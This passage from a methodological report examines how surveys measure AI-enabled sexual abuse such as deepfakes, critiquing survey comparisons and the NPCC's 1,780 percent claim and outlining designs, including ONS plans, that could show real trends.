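The age difference lowers the 2026 figure because some respondents, such as the 16-year-olds, could still become victims before turning 18, while most of the 2021 respondents were already adults. If the three ages are equally common, the 2026 respondents had on average about eight months of childhood left. Suppose that 21.3 percent of people become victims by age 18, and that their first experiences are spread evenly between the ages of 10 and 17. Eight months then accounts for about 1.8 points of the 6.4-point fall.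 But the oldest people in the 2021 sample grew up when fewer children had smartphones, which would have lowered the 2021 figure.

The change of mode probably makes a measured fall less likely, since people tend to report sensitive experiences more often when no interviewer is listening. The change from random dialing to a panel could raise or lower the estimate.

The 2026 figure is 30 percent lower than the 2021 figure of 21.3 percent, and its confidence interval of 13.3 to 16.6 percent is far below it. Cubitt and colleagues understate this gap when they say that, given "marginal sampling differences," their estimates "align" with the 2021 findings. Chance could reasonably explain only the smaller drop in image sharing, from 7.6 to 6.4 percent of all respondents.

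Some of the fall could be real, since 16 percent of the girls who were victims in the 2026 survey said it had happened on Omegle, a video chat site that closed in 2023. But respondents' ages, the survey mode and the sample all changed between the two surveys, so we can't assume that the fall is real. Analysts could remove the age difference by recalculating the 2021 results for 16- to 18-year-olds only. Even then, the comparison would not show a trend in AI-enabled abuse, because the 2021 survey did not ask about AI.

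### The 1,780 percent claim

The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which represents British police leaders, wrote in *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025) that sexual deepfakes were believed to have "increased in prevalence by 1,780%" from 2019 to 2024. A reader could easily take this to mean the share of people who are victims grew to almost 19 times its earlier level.

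The 1,780 percent increase measures content, not people. *Deconstructing deepfake abuse* (Ali, 2025) gives the same percentage as growth in the volume of pornographic deepfakes online, but from 2019 to 2023 instead of 2024. The NPCC refers readers to a literature review, probably Crest Advisory's *Examining the Social and Psychological Impact of Deepfakes*. Crest Advisory, the consultancy that also ran the police's survey on deepfakes, cites a 2019 analysis by the company Deeptrace in a submission to Ofcom. The analysis covered 14,678 deepfake videos, 96 percent of them sexual. If that was the starting point, an increase of 1,780 percent means about 276,000 videos.

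Another count shows much slower growth. Euronews (2023) reported that the number of deepfake videos online had risen by 550 percent since 2019. From the same starting point, that would be about 95,000 videos. Almost all deepfake videos were sexual in both years, so the difference between the counts is unlikely to come from including other kinds of deepfake. The two counts may have covered different websites.

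Neither count can be converted into a number of victims. The NPCC mentions one creator who had posted more than 1,800 videos, or 12 percent of Deeptrace's total. According to Crest Advisory, most deepfakes on mainstream sites show public figures in entertainment, so thousands of new videos may add few new victims. Videos also accumulate, so the total can grow even if the rate of production doesn't. If people had made the first 14,678 over two years and continued at the same pace for another four, the total would have tripled.

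The police's own survey does not provide a trend either. Crest Advisory's figures imply that about 102 of its 1,700 respondents, or 6 percent, said in April 2025 that they had been victims of a sexual or intimate deepfake. The ten-country survey from 2023 found 2.2 percent, but it covered different populations and asked different questions, so comparing the two figures would not show whether prevalence rose. Crest Advisory also warns against generalizing from its survey. About half of the 102 said they had gone to the police, whereas the NPCC says only 4 percent of people who reported abuse to the Revenge Porn Helpline had done so. The two groups may have had very different experiences, or some of the survey answers may be wrong.

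### Designs that can show a trend

The simplest design is to repeat the same questions in an official survey with a random sample. The ONS asked largely the same questions about sexual assault from 2004 to 2025. For long-term comparisons, it uses only people aged 16 to 59, which keeps the population the same. In that group, the share who experienced sexual assault in the past year rose from 1.7 percent in the year to March 2015 to 2.4 percent ten years later.

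Detecting a trend in rare abuse requires a large sample. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in prevalence from 2 to 2.5 percent, researchers would need about 13,800 respondents in each year, even with simple random samples. Falling participation can also distort a long series. The Crime Survey's response rate was 64 percent in the year to March 2020, 42 percent when interviewing resumed after the pandemic, and 48 percent in the latest year, according to ONS's *Improving crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026).

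#### Overlapping the old and new wording

When a question has to change, researchers can give the old version to a random half of respondents and the new version to the rest. If 2 percent say yes to the old question and 3 percent to the new one, the new wording raises the estimate by a factor of 1.5. Analysts can then divide later results by 1.5 to compare them with earlier years. But with 5,000 people in each half, the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.9, so the adjusted results would be too imprecise to detect modest growth.

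The ONS tested new questions on domestic abuse in this way from April 2023 to March 2025 before adopting them fully. It advises caution with its sexual assault estimates for those two years because they come from only half of the sample, which widens the margin of error by about 40 percent.

An overlap does not prevent every problem. In the first year after the full switch, the estimate for domestic abuse rose from 7.8 to 9.6 percent. The ONS believes that some of the increase is real, but that changes to the questionnaire and how it was introduced probably affected the size of the increase.

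The ONS did not run its old and new questions on sexual victimization at the same time. It removed the old ones in April 2025 and introduced the new ones that October. The latest estimate is 2.1 percent and the previous year's was 1.9 percent, but the ONS warns in *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) that the figures are not comparable. The new measure includes sharing or receiving intimate images, among other additions.

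#### Returning to the same people

In a recontacted panel, researchers interview the same people every year. This removes differences between samples and, as with bounding, limits telescoping in the later interviews. But some people drop out, and the first interview may change how respondents answer the second.

The ONS began testing a panel in October 2022, interviewing people first at home and then by telephone. The two rounds gave substantially different estimates of crime. Possible reasons included dropout, the change of interview mode, differences between interviewers and telescoping. Because the mode changed between rounds, a simple comparison could not separate these causes. A panel meant to track AI-enabled harassment should therefore keep the same mode and add new respondents each year to show whether repeated interviews affect the answers.

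#### Measuring awareness

Researchers can also ask everyone the same awareness question each year, such as whether they knew before the survey that AI can turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. In the example below, true prevalence is 2 percent in both years. All victims who know about the technology recognize that AI was used, but only a fifth of victims who don't know about it do.

| | First year | Second year |
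|---|---:|---:|
| People who know about the technology | 25% | 75% |
| Reported rate among those who know | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Reported rate among those who do not | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Overall reported rate | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Overall rate with awareness held at 25% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The overall rate doubles, but the rates within each group do not change. Holding awareness at its first-year level removes the false trend.

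Real data would be less tidy. Some people learn about the technology because they become victims, so awareness is partly a result of the abuse. People who learned about it early may also face different risks from those who learned later. And someone can know that nudify apps exist but not recognize their output. Researchers should publish the adjusted trend beside the unadjusted one.

### What official surveys plan

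The ONS scheduled a test of an online Crime Survey for October 2026 and expects the first results in spring 2027. The test includes some questions on domestic abuse and experiments on how survey mode and question order affect answers. Those experiments could help the ONS keep its trends comparable over time if the survey moves online. The ONS is also reviewing how it develops questionnaires, after the problem with measuring anti-social behavior.

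The ONS planned to add questions on crime and bullying to its children's survey in autumn 2026. It is also developing an online Safety During Childhood Survey for people aged 16 to 25, and aims to publish the first results by the end of March 2027 if a large field test succeeds. Its fuller release on sexual offences against adults, *Sexual offences in England and Wales overview*, is provisionally due on March 11, 2027.

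None of these plans includes a firm commitment to measure AI-enabled harassment. The new adult questions cover sharing intimate images, but the ONS left out making deepfakes because no specific law prohibited it at the time of the research. It says it will consider adding the topic now that Parliament has created an offense. It also left out voyeurism because victims often do not know it has happened, and the same objection applies to fake images that nobody shares. If the ONS added a question on making deepfakes in April 2027 and kept its usual publication schedule, it could not compare two full years until about July 2029.
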